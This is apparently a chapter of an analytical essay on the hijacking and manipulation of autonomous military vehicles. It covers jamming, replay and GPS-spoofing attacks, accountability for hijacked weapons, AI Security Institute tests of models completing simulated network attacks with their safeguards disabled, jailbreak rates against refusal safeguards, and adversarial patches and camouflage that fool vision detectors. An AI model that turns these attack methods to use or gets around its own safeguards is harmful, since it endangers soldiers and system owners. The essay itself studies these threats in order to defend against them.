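### What an enemy could do with it

Some weapons could do far more harm than others if they were compromised and turned on their owners. Scharre measures this by "damage potential", the harm a system could do before a person could correct it. It depends on the system's weapons, ammunition, range and speed, and on how long people need to notice and respond.

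He compares three weapons that hunt enemy radars and could all use the same sensor and targeting software. HARM, a homing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it is destroyed when it strikes, so it can hit only one wrong target. A hypothetical fully autonomous drone could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and fire missiles at wrong targets until it ran out.

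Scharre's comparison concerns weapons that misidentify targets by mistake. A hijacker could do more damage with the same drone by choosing the target and the moment, whereas a malfunctioning drone strikes whatever is in range.

The gun matters most on the supply vehicle because a hijacker could kill most of the platoon with it in a minute. Even a safety device can be a target. Danks points out that if a weapon has an off button, the enemy will try very hard to press it. He would rather have a person look at the weapon and its surroundings and decide whether to launch, knowing that a recall may be impossible.

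### Whether commanders may ask soldiers to rely on it

Work on trust gives some support to the moral premise that nobody may ask people to rely on a weapon that an enemy can turn on them. Roff and Danks (2018), in *"Trust but Verify": The Difficulty of Trusting Autonomous Weapons Systems*, distinguish trust that needs only predictability from a deeper trust that rests on understanding another party's values, beliefs and dispositions. Their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, call these "thin" and "thick" trust. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle, but they need thick trust in one another because training cannot cover every situation they will meet and each has to know why the others act as they do.

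Weapons that plan and adapt behave in new ways, so thin trust is hard to achieve, and they do not have human reasons that a soldier could come to know. Roff and Danks conclude that more autonomy brings less trust, at least in the near future, and that soldiers cannot develop the trust they need under current buying, training and deployment practices.

The threat of hacking makes this worse, because a hijacker could make everything a soldier has learned about the vehicle useless. But Roff and Danks do not recommend refusing such systems. In their slides, they suggest a specialised handler like those who work with military animals, training with the whole unit, and a development process that lets everyone involved understand the weapon. They think armies may need all three.

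It may also be acceptable to ask soldiers to rely on a system they cannot fully trust. Commanders routinely ask soldiers to rely on things they have reason to doubt, such as old maps and the unit on their flank, and few orders would be lawful if doubt made that wrong.

A bigger problem is that crewed weapons also run on complex software. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, probably far more than a tracked vehicle that carries water. As Scharre recounts, eight F-22s once lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line, and hackers showed in 2015 that they could remotely take over the steering and brakes of ordinary cars. Radios and guided missiles contain software too. A rule against relying on any weapon that an enemy might turn against its users would therefore exclude crewed military aircraft as well as robots.

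A rule that rejected any system merely because it could be hacked or manipulated would also prevent armies from arming their own soldiers. A sentry can believe a forged order, and an officer can take a bribe or give in to blackmail.

### A fleet with one flaw

Someone who wants to keep the rule for autonomous weapons has to find a relevant difference between them and crewed weapons or people. The best candidates are speed, scale and shared flaws.

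Speed matters because a supervisor who cannot react in time cannot stop a system's errors. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements overall. The human operators did not prevent either shoot-down, but Scharre credits them with stopping the system before the errors led to what he calls mass fratricide. A fully autonomous Patriot might have kept firing on friendly aircraft.

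The table shows how scale and shared flaws affect risk for a hypothetical army with 1,000 supply vehicles. In the first column, each vehicle has a 0.001 chance of being lost to an attack in a given month, independently of the others. In the second, the enemy has a 0.001 chance of finding one exploit that works on all of them. In the third, the army runs ten different versions of the software on 100 vehicles each, and the enemy has an independent 0.001 chance of finding an exploit for each version.

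| | Independent failures | One exploit for all | Ten software versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected losses per month | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of losing none | 37% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Chance of losing 10 or more | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| Chance of losing 200 or more | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |

All three fleets lose one vehicle a month on average, so a purchasing office that looks only at averages would see no difference between them. But an army that can replace one vehicle a month could still lose a battle if all 1,000 failed on the same day, and an enemy with the exploit would probably save it for such a battle.

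The shared flaw also makes the fleet's safety record misleading. Over five years, the fleet with independent failures would lose about 60 vehicles. The fleet in which one exploit works on every vehicle would have a 94% chance of losing none, and in that case its users would reasonably think it was the safer fleet.

Running ten versions of the software instead of one makes losing the whole fleet at once much less likely, but losing 100 vehicles at once becomes ten times as likely as losing the whole fleet was before. The army also has to maintain ten programs, each with its own errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many vehicles the army can tolerate losing at once.

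Scharre sees human diversity as a natural protection against this kind of failure. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake, and most would ignore a radio message telling them to attack friendly forces. He is probably right about an order that crude, but a plausible false order to gather at a particular crossroads might fool many units. Training can also give people a shared flaw. After the Patriot shoot-downs, an Army investigation criticised the whole Patriot community for "trusting the system without question".

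Crewed aircraft of the same type share software, and therefore flaws, just as autonomous weapons do. These shared flaws justify limiting how many machines of any kind one exploit can reach. The limit should be stricter for machines with no crew aboard to shut them down.

### Harm from one's own equipment

Many people feel that being killed by a machine from their own side is worse than being killed by the enemy. If so, a commander should give more weight to a death caused by a hijacked vehicle than to a death from enemy fire.

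Suppose that 20 soldiers in a brigade die each year carrying supplies on foot. If the brigade used autonomous vehicles, 12 would die, 8 from enemy fire and 4 from hijacked vehicles. Someone who counts a death from a hijacking as more than three times as bad as a death from enemy fire would keep the soldiers on foot (at exactly three times, the options are equal, since 8 + 3 × 4 = 20). Eight more soldiers would then die each year, which would be hard to explain to their families.

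Some reasons for the extra weight are about extra harm. Soldiers relax around their own vehicle, so a hijacking may catch them in the open, but those casualties are already included in the 4. A unit that has suffered a hijacking may also abandon other machines that would have protected it. A commander should add that harm to the total instead of using a multiplier to account for it.

An army has a special duty not to issue equipment that kills its own people, which is a good reason to spend heavily on security. But it also has a duty not to send people on foot through enemy fire when it has a safer option.

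The more convincing objection is that the vehicle may shift risk from one group to another. If the platoon walking beside the vehicle would otherwise carry the supplies on foot, each member is safer with the vehicle. But if the vehicle protects the supply company's drivers by endangering an infantry platoon, the infantry can fairly complain even if total deaths fall.

It is also not obvious that a hijacking counts as harm from one's own side. Armies have long known that an enemy could capture their guns and fire on them with those guns. They kept using guns and taught crews to disable them before retreating.

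### Who answers for a hijacked weapon

An attacker who hacks an autonomous gun and turns it on its own platoon is to blame for the deaths, just as if he had physically captured the gun. Someone on the platoon's side may still be accountable for leaving the gun vulnerable to hacking.

The commander is usually considered responsible for an autonomous weapon. Scharre notes that whoever employs the weapon remains responsible for making sure its use is lawful, and that its commander is responsible for the consequences. Danks adds that in Western militaries the person who deployed the weapon will be held to account if something goes wrong, so they have a strong reason not to use it until they really trust it.

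This works when the commander knew about the weakness. But suppose the supplier finds a flaw in March and finishes a fix in May. The army's approval office wants to test the fix until July, and an enemy uses the flaw in June. Nobody has told the commander about the flaw. The supplier can blame the approval office, the office can blame its testing rules, and everyone can blame the hacker. Cools and Maathuis warn that without well-defined accountability, autonomous weapons could produce "organised irresponsibility", and this would be a good example.

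An army can avoid much of this by dividing the responsibility before it deploys anything:

- the supplier answers for flaws that it knew about and did not report;
- a named official signs for the risk that remains, including the risk of waiting for a fix;
- the commander receives a list of known weaknesses and answers for ignoring it;
- the operator answers for failing to stop the vehicle, but only if they had a fair chance to notice and act.

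Klincewicz worries about cases in which everyone acts in good faith and an autonomous weapon kills innocent people anyway. In a hijacking, at least one person has acted in bad faith, though investigators may never learn who. Even if they never do, the division above would still matter, because it sets out what the people who could have prevented the attack owe the victims. It also gives soldiers a test they can apply without understanding the software. If no official will sign for the remaining risk, they have good reason to refuse the vehicle.

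### Three standards for the ground vehicle

The strictest standard would accept only systems that cannot be compromised, which would rule out all computers if applied consistently. The supply vehicle fails it with or without a gun, and so does the planning aid at headquarters. Removing the vehicle's radio, satellite receiver and software updates would not be enough, since it could still be compromised through a mechanic's laptop. Even if a vehicle did meet the standard, nobody could demonstrate it, because testers can miss a vulnerability.

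A more forgiving standard is that the system should be no worse than the alternative. Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics at the University of Portsmouth, assumes that ethics in war is a matter of better and worse choices in seemingly impossible situations. Suppose that carrying supplies on foot causes 3 casualties per 100 trips, that using the vehicle causes 1 without any hacking, and that each hijacking of the unarmed vehicle causes 2 on average. The vehicle is then the better choice if enemies hijack it on fewer than 1 trip in 100. Nobody knows the true rate, but the army only has to judge whether it is above or below 1%, which is easier than estimating it.

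The result depends heavily on the alternative. If an unarmed vehicle is available, the armed vehicle should be compared with that, not with soldiers on foot. Suppose the gun saves 1 casualty per 1,000 trips, and a hijacking causes 10 casualties if the vehicle is armed and 2 if it is unarmed. The gun is then worth having only if hijackings happen on fewer than 1 in 8,000 trips. An army would struggle to show that by testing, because its trials don't include an enemy who is saving an exploit for later.

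Comparing averages also leaves out the danger of losing a whole fleet at once. A third standard therefore requires a limit on the harm from any one compromise. Suppose the unarmed vehicle's gearing keeps it to 6 kilometres an hour whatever the software does, and a soldier walking behind can pull a cord that cuts the motor's power within five seconds. A hijacker could drive it about eight metres before the power was cut, so troops who stayed ten metres away would not be run over. The army could also send each update to 20 vehicles first and wait before sending it to the rest. That would limit the harm from a bad update, but not from a flaw that every vehicle already has.

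The same cord is much less useful on the armed version, because a gun that fires 600 rounds a minute can fire 50 in five seconds, in the middle of a platoon. Five seconds is no help for the planning aid, since nobody can recall a stolen plan. Headquarters would have to limit which documents the aid can read and have an officer check its routes against other sources.

A limit on harm cannot be the only standard, because a vehicle could meet it and still be useless if enemies stopped it every day. It makes most sense to reject any system that exceeds the limit, then choose among the rest by comparing them with the alternatives. On these invented figures, the unarmed vehicle could be accepted for carrying supplies, but the armed one could not. Casualty evacuation needs a separate decision, because a wounded soldier has to ride on the vehicle and cannot stay ten metres away from it.

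## Attacks on links, navigation and onboard software

To judge whether enemies would hijack the supply vehicle on more than 1 trip in 100, an army needs a list of the ways they could reach it. An engineer can make one by marking every point where information enters or leaves the system. At each point, the engineer asks what would happen if an enemy blocked the information (jamming), read it (interception), faked it (spoofing) or recorded genuine information and sent it again later (replay). The engineer also asks whether anything that arrives there could change the software.

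The table covers only outsiders.

| Part | What the attacker needs | What the user would see | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link | a receiver or transmitter within range | frozen video if jammed, nothing if intercepted | encryption, authenticated commands, a safe action when the link fails |
| Satellite navigation | a transmitter that can reach the vehicle's antenna | a normal position display while the vehicle drifts | comparison with wheels, camera and motion sensors |
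| Onboard computers | a software flaw and a way to send data to it | odd behaviour, or nothing | signed software and few ways in |
| Ground station | a captured control unit or a way into its software | commands that the operator did not give | short logins, separate keys for each vehicle |
| Connected networks | a first foothold, such as a stolen password | usually nothing until plans leak or change | separated networks, fast repairs, monitoring |

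Each defence protects only the part of the system it was designed for. Encrypting the radio link, for example, does not stop false satellite navigation signals, because they come in through a different antenna.

### The radio link

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the vehicle receives on, so that the vehicle can't pick out the operator's signal. In open space, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If a vehicle drives from its operator towards an enemy jammer 3 kilometres away, then after 1 kilometre the jammer is twice as far from the vehicle as the operator is, and needs four times the operator's power to match the operator's signal. After 2.5 kilometres, it needs only one twenty-fifth of the operator's power. Hills and trees change these figures, but the link is generally weakest close to the enemy, where a platoon would most like to send a machine instead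 of a person. Radios that hop between frequencies make jamming harder but not impossible.

When an enemy jams the control link, the operator's video freezes and the vehicle stops responding to commands. The same thing happens when the vehicle drives behind a hill, so designers give it a preset action for a lost link, such as stopping, carrying on or driving home. An enemy who can jam the link can therefore trigger that action at will. If the preset action is to stop, the enemy can make the vehicle stop in the open. If it is to drive home by satellite navigation, the vehicle depends on signals that the enemy may be able to forge.

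Interception can be as simple as recording a video feed, as militants in Iraq did with Predator drones. Encryption prevents an enemy from reading the feed, but it doesn't hide the transmission. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reported that Russian developers were fielding radio detectors to counter Ukrainian interceptor drones. Signals from a platoon operator's control unit can also show an enemy where to aim artillery.

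To forge a command, an attacker has to get past authentication. The control unit attaches a short code to each command, calculated from the command and a secret key, and the vehicle rejects any command whose code is wrong. With a 64-bit code, a random guess succeeds about once in 18 billion billion tries, so an attacker has a better chance of succeeding by stealing the key.

An attacker can replay a command without having the key. For example, the attacker might record a genuine "resume driving" command in the morning and transmit it again at noon, when the vehicle is waiting beside a wounded soldier. The code is correct because the operator's own unit produced it, and the attacker doesn't need to be able to read the message. The usual defence is to number the commands and use the number when calculating the code. The vehicle then ignores any number it has already accepted. This fails if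 the count returns to zero whenever someone switches the vehicle off, which is an easy mistake to make and to test for.

### How false signals mislead a navigation filter

A navigation filter is a program that combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of position. It repeatedly predicts the current position from the last estimate and the measured speed, then moves that prediction part of the way towards a new measurement. This works well when sensor errors are random, because many of them cancel out, but a spoofer's errors all point the same way and so don't cancel out.

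On 19 June 2012, University of Texas researchers tested this at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as a Hornet Mini, an uncrewed helicopter about five feet long, of a kind police use. The university owned the aircraft and had not modified it. It cost about $80,000, according to *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), an account from WNCG, the university's wireless research group.

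The helicopter was hovering autonomously at about 60 feet, some 620 metres from the team's transmitter. The false signals made its receiver register a climb that wasn't happening, so the autopilot descended. A safety pilot took over just before the helicopter would have hit the ground, at a height of 10 feet according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2012). From this test and others at the university, the team concluded that it had achieved short-term control in all three dimensions.

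The helicopter measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height that the satellite receiver reported. But the filter used the receiver's vertical speed in its prediction step, which was enough for the attack to work.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose the filter updates once a second and corrects a share *K* of the gap between its prediction and the altimeter. The spoofer adds a false climb of *u* metres per second, and the altimeter is accurate. If the estimated height is too high by *e* metres, then one second later the error is

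(1 − *K*)(*e* + *u*)

and it stops growing when *e* = *u*(1 − *K*)/*K*. With invented values of *K* = 0.1 and *u* = 2, the error settles at 18 metres, or about 60 feet. An autopilot trying to hold a height of 18 metres would by then have put the helicopter on the ground, although the altimeter had been right the whole time.

The same example suggests a defence. Once the error has settled, the altimeter reads 20 metres below the filter's prediction every second. A filter that only blends its sensors outputs a height between the true one and the false one. If it also checks the size of the gap, it can raise an alarm or stop using the satellite receiver.

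That check is harder on the supply vehicle because its wheels measure distance travelled, not position, so their errors add up. If wheel slip normally causes an error of 1% of the distance, engineers have to tolerate a disagreement of 20 metres after 2 kilometres. A spoofer who shifts the position 15 metres sideways over that distance stays within the tolerance and can still put the vehicle in a ditch. A camera that recognises landmarks can catch the drift, unless an enemy has found a way to mislead it too.

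In the Texas experiment, the spoofer had to know the helicopter's true position to within metres at every moment, and Shepard and colleagues found that crashing an aircraft was easy but steering it precisely was hard. Marine Corps Times' *School 'Spoofs' Drone, Warns of Hijackings* (2012) put the cost of the transmitter at under $1,000, but the attack also required expertise. The team had studied the subject for several years, and estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide could build such a device from scratch with a year of dedicated effort. The team also warned that cheaper equipment could confuse a drone without taking control of it.

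The test used civilian signals, which in 2012 had no encryption or proof of origin. Encrypted military signals are far harder to forge. The defences the team listed included digital signatures on the satellite signals, detectors for unusual signal power, and antennas that help a receiver tell genuine signals from false ones. The team considered none of them foolproof. It recommended testing civilian drones over 18 pounds against four standard attacks in a laboratory. To pass, a drone would have to detect each attack or be unaffected by it. Detection is useful only if the machine can then navigate without satellites, or at least stop safely.

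### Iran's account of the 2011 capture

In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost undamaged American surveillance drone, the RQ-170 that Klincewicz cited as a possible case of hijacking. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's communication links, which made it switch to an autopilot that steered home by satellite navigation. According to the engineer, Iran then sent false coordinates, so the drone landed in Iran as if it had reached its base in Afghanistan.

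Each step of this story is possible in principle, but nobody has confirmed it. Shepard and colleagues called the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. Some experts suggested that if the drone was programmed to switch to civilian signals whenever it lost the military ones, Iran could have jammed the military signals and forged the civilian ones. When WNCG published its account in July 2012, neither the CIA nor the Department of Defense had explained the loss.

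Even so, within a year AIN was writing about "the evidence of the Sentinel [RQ-170] capture" as though spoofing were the established cause. A buyer shouldn't count the incident as a known hijacking when estimating how often hijackings happen. It is still a reason to check every fallback mode, because a machine may switch from a well-protected main system to a poorly protected backup when an enemy attacks it.

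### Onboard computers, ground station and networks

To break into software, an attacker needs an exploitable flaw and a way to send data to it. On a vehicle, that might be the radio or the port that receives updates. An intruder who breaks into the steering computer can do whatever that computer can do, and may also be able to make the status display look normal.

Besides fixing flaws, designers can remove routes that an attacker could use. A vehicle that accepts only twenty types of short command over the radio gives an intruder fewer ways in than one that also accepts files. Designers can also make the vehicle run only software with the maker's digital signature, which shows who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The signature check protects the vehicle from outsiders but not from someone who has broken into the maker's own systems.

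The ground station may be an easier target than the vehicle. It is probably a ruggedised tablet, it holds the keys for the radio link and someone carries it near the front line. An enemy who captures it while it is switched on can send commands with valid codes. It helps if logins expire quickly and headquarters can cancel a lost tablet's keys. Each vehicle should also have its own keys. If all 1,000 vehicles in a fleet share one key, an army could lose the whole fleet in a day because of a single captured tablet.

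Headquarters is exposed to the same attacks as any office. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* summarises the annual report of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which covers the year to August 2026. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways: flaws in public-facing applications, deceptive emails, misuse of valid accounts and flaws in remote services. Although these were not battlefield networks, an enemy who wants the platoon's supply route will probably try a clerk's password before attacking the planning aid, and the staff might not notice the breach until the platoon is ambushed.

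### Confirmed cases and claims from Ukraine

Jamming is the threat with the strongest evidence in the war in Ukraine, because both armies have spent heavily on getting round it. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) describes a race between Russia and Ukraine to build drones with onboard AI, partly to bypass electronic warfare. The same month, *Drone debris found in Ukraine suggests Russia using new tech from Iran* (South China Morning Post, 2025) reported that Ukrainians collecting debris after a Russian attack had found a drone with a camera, an AI computer, a radio link for remote piloting and an anti-jamming unit. The debris is physical evidence of the hardware, but the claim that the anti-jamming unit came from Iran rests on the judgement of Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone expert, who pointed to the style of the labels.

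Other reports rely on claims from only one side. SOFX's *Ukraine's Engineers Say Russia's Shahed Drones Use AI and Telegram Bots* (2025) relays an article in The Economist in which Ukrainian engineers said they had found evidence that Russia was controlling drones in real time through the messaging service Telegram. If they are right, the radio link in the table has to include a commercial company and whatever network carries its messages.

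The Record, a cybersecurity news site, has also reported a cyberattack on the distribution of drone software. The attack affected the terminals used to install "1001", firmware from Russian developers that removes the manufacturer's flight limits from commercial drones and makes them more resistant to satellite-navigation spoofing. Nobody claimed responsibility, and the extent of the damage was unclear. The developers say that around 200,000 drones had received the firmware. An attack of this kind could reduce the supply of modified drones even if the attacker never gained access to a drone.

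The evidence for malware in Ukrainian drones is weaker. The malware may reportedly burn out the USB port when a Russian plugs in a captured drone, block reprogramming or reveal the location of whoever flies the drone next. Euromaidan Press (2025) repeats this from a Forbes analysis and a Reddit post with a video. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine using drones loaded with malware to disrupt Russian operations* relies on Forbes, unnamed analysts and a video that appears to come from Russian sources. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* cites supporters of Ukraine on X who follow Russian Telegram channels.

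The three news articles are therefore much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. Ukraine would also benefit if Russian soldiers believed the story, whether or not it was true. The story is still plausible, and a workshop that examines captured drones can protect itself cheaply by using a computer that isn't connected to anything else.

None of these reports establishes that an enemy took control of a military drone in flight. For the supply vehicle, an army can expect routine jamming and should plan for capture. It has much less evidence about how often an enemy would take over the steering, and because both sides are secretive, there could be more cases than the public record suggests.

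### Control without radio

Jamming does less damage to a machine that needs fewer messages. If the supply vehicle can follow a track with its own camera, a jammed link stops the operator from supervising it but doesn't stop the delivery. On an attack drone, the operator can choose the target and leave the last stretch to onboard software, which keeps tracking the target after the signal fails. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises American forces to presume that most future operations will take place with poor connections or none, and sees such tracking as one way to cope. (The report's funders include defence and AI companies, which may sell the remedy.)

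Onboard autonomy does not remove the other threats in the table. The vehicle can still follow false satellite signals or run altered software, and it relies more on its camera, which an enemy can mislead with a painted board. The ability to continue without a link lets the vehicle deliver water to a platoon under jamming, but it would be alarming on the version with a machine gun, because an operator who can't reach the vehicle can't stop it. A designer could let the unarmed functions continue when the link fails but lock the gun immediately.

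Fibre-optic control keeps the operator in charge. The machine unwinds a thin glass cable behind it, and commands and video travel through it as light. Both sides in the war in Ukraine fly small drones this way. Because the link uses no radio signal, radio jammers cannot disrupt it and radio detectors cannot pick it up. An enemy would have to reach the cable to intercept or forge a message.

The drawbacks of a cable are mostly mechanical. It can snag or break, its length limits the vehicle's range, and its spool takes up weight that could have been cargo. A cable lying on the ground may also lead an enemy back to the operator. It suits a drone on a one-way flight better than a supply vehicle that goes back and forth all day on a track with heavy foot and vehicle traffic. The control unit still runs software, and an intruder who got into it would have a jam-proof link to the vehicle.

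### What AI does to the attacker's costs

Danks would judge a weapon by the effort an enemy needs to trick it. AI is reducing that effort for attacks on software and networks. The best public measurements come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practice attacks.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported tests of a model from the American company Anthropic. One test range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results from a newer version of the same model, including the first success on Cooling Tower,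 which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

| Range | Reported in 2026 | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | April | Mythos Preview | none |
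| Cooling Tower | May | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first two ranges had weak protection and no defenders. Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI took five months to build the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

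Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, an enemy could make a hundred attempts for about $17,000, too little to deter a state.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections, and no security team was watching. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without having to hack their way in. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

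Of the systems the platoon depends on, the planning aid's network at headquarters is most like these ranges. The vehicle's computers are not much like a Windows office network, so the evaluation company Irregular's tests, which use real software and hardware, are more relevant to them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate on hard challenges of 39% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". AI helps jammers and spoofers much less, because they still need a transmitter, enough power and a place within range of the vehicle.

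Safeguards make attacks harder. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. This may be too pessimistic, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts. But a patient enemy can wait for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer watching. Haigh expects these to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

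Attackers already seem to be using AI. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* states that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, though some of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

The speed of a fix may matter to the army even more than price. Haigh advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days. In the earlier example, the supplier finished a fix in May and the approval office planned to test it until July. A careful office would not approve new steering software within hours, because a faulty update could itself injure someone. Until the fix is approved, the army can close the path that the flaw depends on, for instance by disabling remote updates, though a mechanic will then have to visit every vehicle.

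## Inputs made to produce wrong outputs

An attacker can use an adversarial input, such as the painted board beside the track, without a password, a software flaw or a transmitter. Encrypting the radio link and signing every update would not help, because the vehicle is running exactly the software its supplier wrote. The attack also differs from data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the detector's training data.

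### Small changes that add up

An adversarial input usually starts from an ordinary one, such as a camera image *x* whose correct label is *y*. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible while staying within a limit ε:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *f* is the model, *L* is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The size is limited because anyone could change the answer by replacing the whole picture. The limit may apply to how much each pixel changes, so that a person notices nothing odd, or to the area changed, so that the change fits on a sheet of paper.

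A very simple detector shows why tiny changes can be enough. It multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight, adds up the results and reports an obstacle if the total is above zero. The pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the average absolute weight is 0.01. The attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. All of these changes push the score down, and together they shift it by

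10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

An obstacle that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2 and disappears, although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of its range.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If all the weights are equal in size and each pixel goes up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.01, a hundredth as much as under attack. A detector can therefore work well on grainy images and still fail against an attacker. The helicopter's navigation filter had the same weakness.

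Modern detectors are neural networks and aren't linear, but an attacker who has a copy of one can calculate how changing each pixel would affect its error, then alter the image in many small steps to increase that error. An attacker without a copy can build a similar model and make an image that fools it, which may also fool the original detector.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) credit Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with one of the founding accounts of such attacks, in 2014, and Tom Brown and colleagues with the adversarial patch, in 2017. A patch changes a small area of the image a lot instead of changing the whole image slightly, and it can be as visible as a poster.

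### Patches and camouflage

An army that cannot edit the pixels inside an enemy's camera can still place a pattern in the camera's view that makes the system produce a wrong output. The pattern has to work after being printed, and despite glare, distance and an awkward angle.

Du, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tried this on three cars. They repeatedly adjusted a digital pattern to lower the detector's objectness score, its confidence that there is an object at a given place. The calculation also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce and abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. They then printed the patterns on coated paper, put them on the roofs of the cars or on the ground around them, and filmed from above. The table shows how much of the normal score was left, on average, for each car.

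| Camera | Patch | Light | Score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, about 40 m up | roof, parked car | sun | 25%, 29% |
| Building, about 40 m up | roof, parked car | shade | 26%, 20% |
| Building, about 40 m up | roof, moving car | both | 34%, 29% |
| Building, about 40 m up | ground, parked car | sun | 43%, 75% |
| Drone, about 60 m up | roof, parked car | sun | 51%, 75% |
| Drone, about 60 m up | roof, parked car | shade | 21% |

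These figures are not success rates, because a patch can lower the score without hiding the object. Suppose the software reports a car when the score is above 0.5, and the car normally scores 0.9. A patch that leaves 75% of the score lowers it to 0.68, so the software still reports the car. The patch would hide the car if it left only 20%, a score of 0.18.

Woo and Lee print the same physical measurements, so their paper does not confirm them independently. It adds the camera heights and new tests on digital images. Average precision combines how many cars the detector finds with how many of its reports are right. It was 56% without a patch, 20% with a random roof patch and 6% with an optimised one. Woo and Lee attribute such drops mainly to the optimised patterns, which is consistent with the objectness scores. These fell by 73% with the optimised roof patch and 29% with the random one.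 But for average precision, covering the roof with a random busy pattern accounted for about 36 of the 50 points lost.

Simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light reduced average precision from 56% to 34% with no patch. They also made the optimised roof patch slightly less effective, so that it cut objectness by 64% instead of 73%.

Patches around the car worked better than roof patches in the digital tests, but roof patches worked better on the real street. Woo and Lee attribute this to the fact that a roof patch moves with the car, while a pattern on the ground depends on exact placement. Their detector, YOLOv3, is an old design, and the attackers knew everything about it.

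Camouflage spreads the pattern over a whole vehicle or uniform. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB presented at a military communications conference, restricts the pattern to the colours of ordinary camouflage and optimises only the shapes. On computer-generated people, average precision was 0.70 with random shapes in those colours and 0.26 with the best pattern. The pattern also worked on detectors it was not designed for, though the average drop ranged from 0.18 to 0.51 depending on the detector. Recolouring the same shapes largely removed the effect. Mud, fading and evening light also change colours, so a uniform that works in the simulation might stop working in the field. The researchers left physical tests for later.

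The success of these attacks also depends on viewing angle. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that most earlier vehicle camouflage worked well from the front, the rear and above but much less well from the side at ground level. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) attributes a similar weakness at low angles to the tyres, which stay visible and reveal the vehicle. A drone looking down should therefore be easier to fool than a camera mounted low on the supply vehicle. Some tests described as physical are also far from field conditions. *R-PGA* (2026), for example, used a 1:24 scale model car covered in stickers as the target.

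Other attacks are meant to control what a machine does instead of hiding something from it. A drone that follows a person usually judges distance by the size of the box its tracking software draws around them. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer until the box returns to its original size. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) uses an umbrella printed with a pattern that makes the software draw the box around a small part of the umbrella, so the drone keeps approaching.

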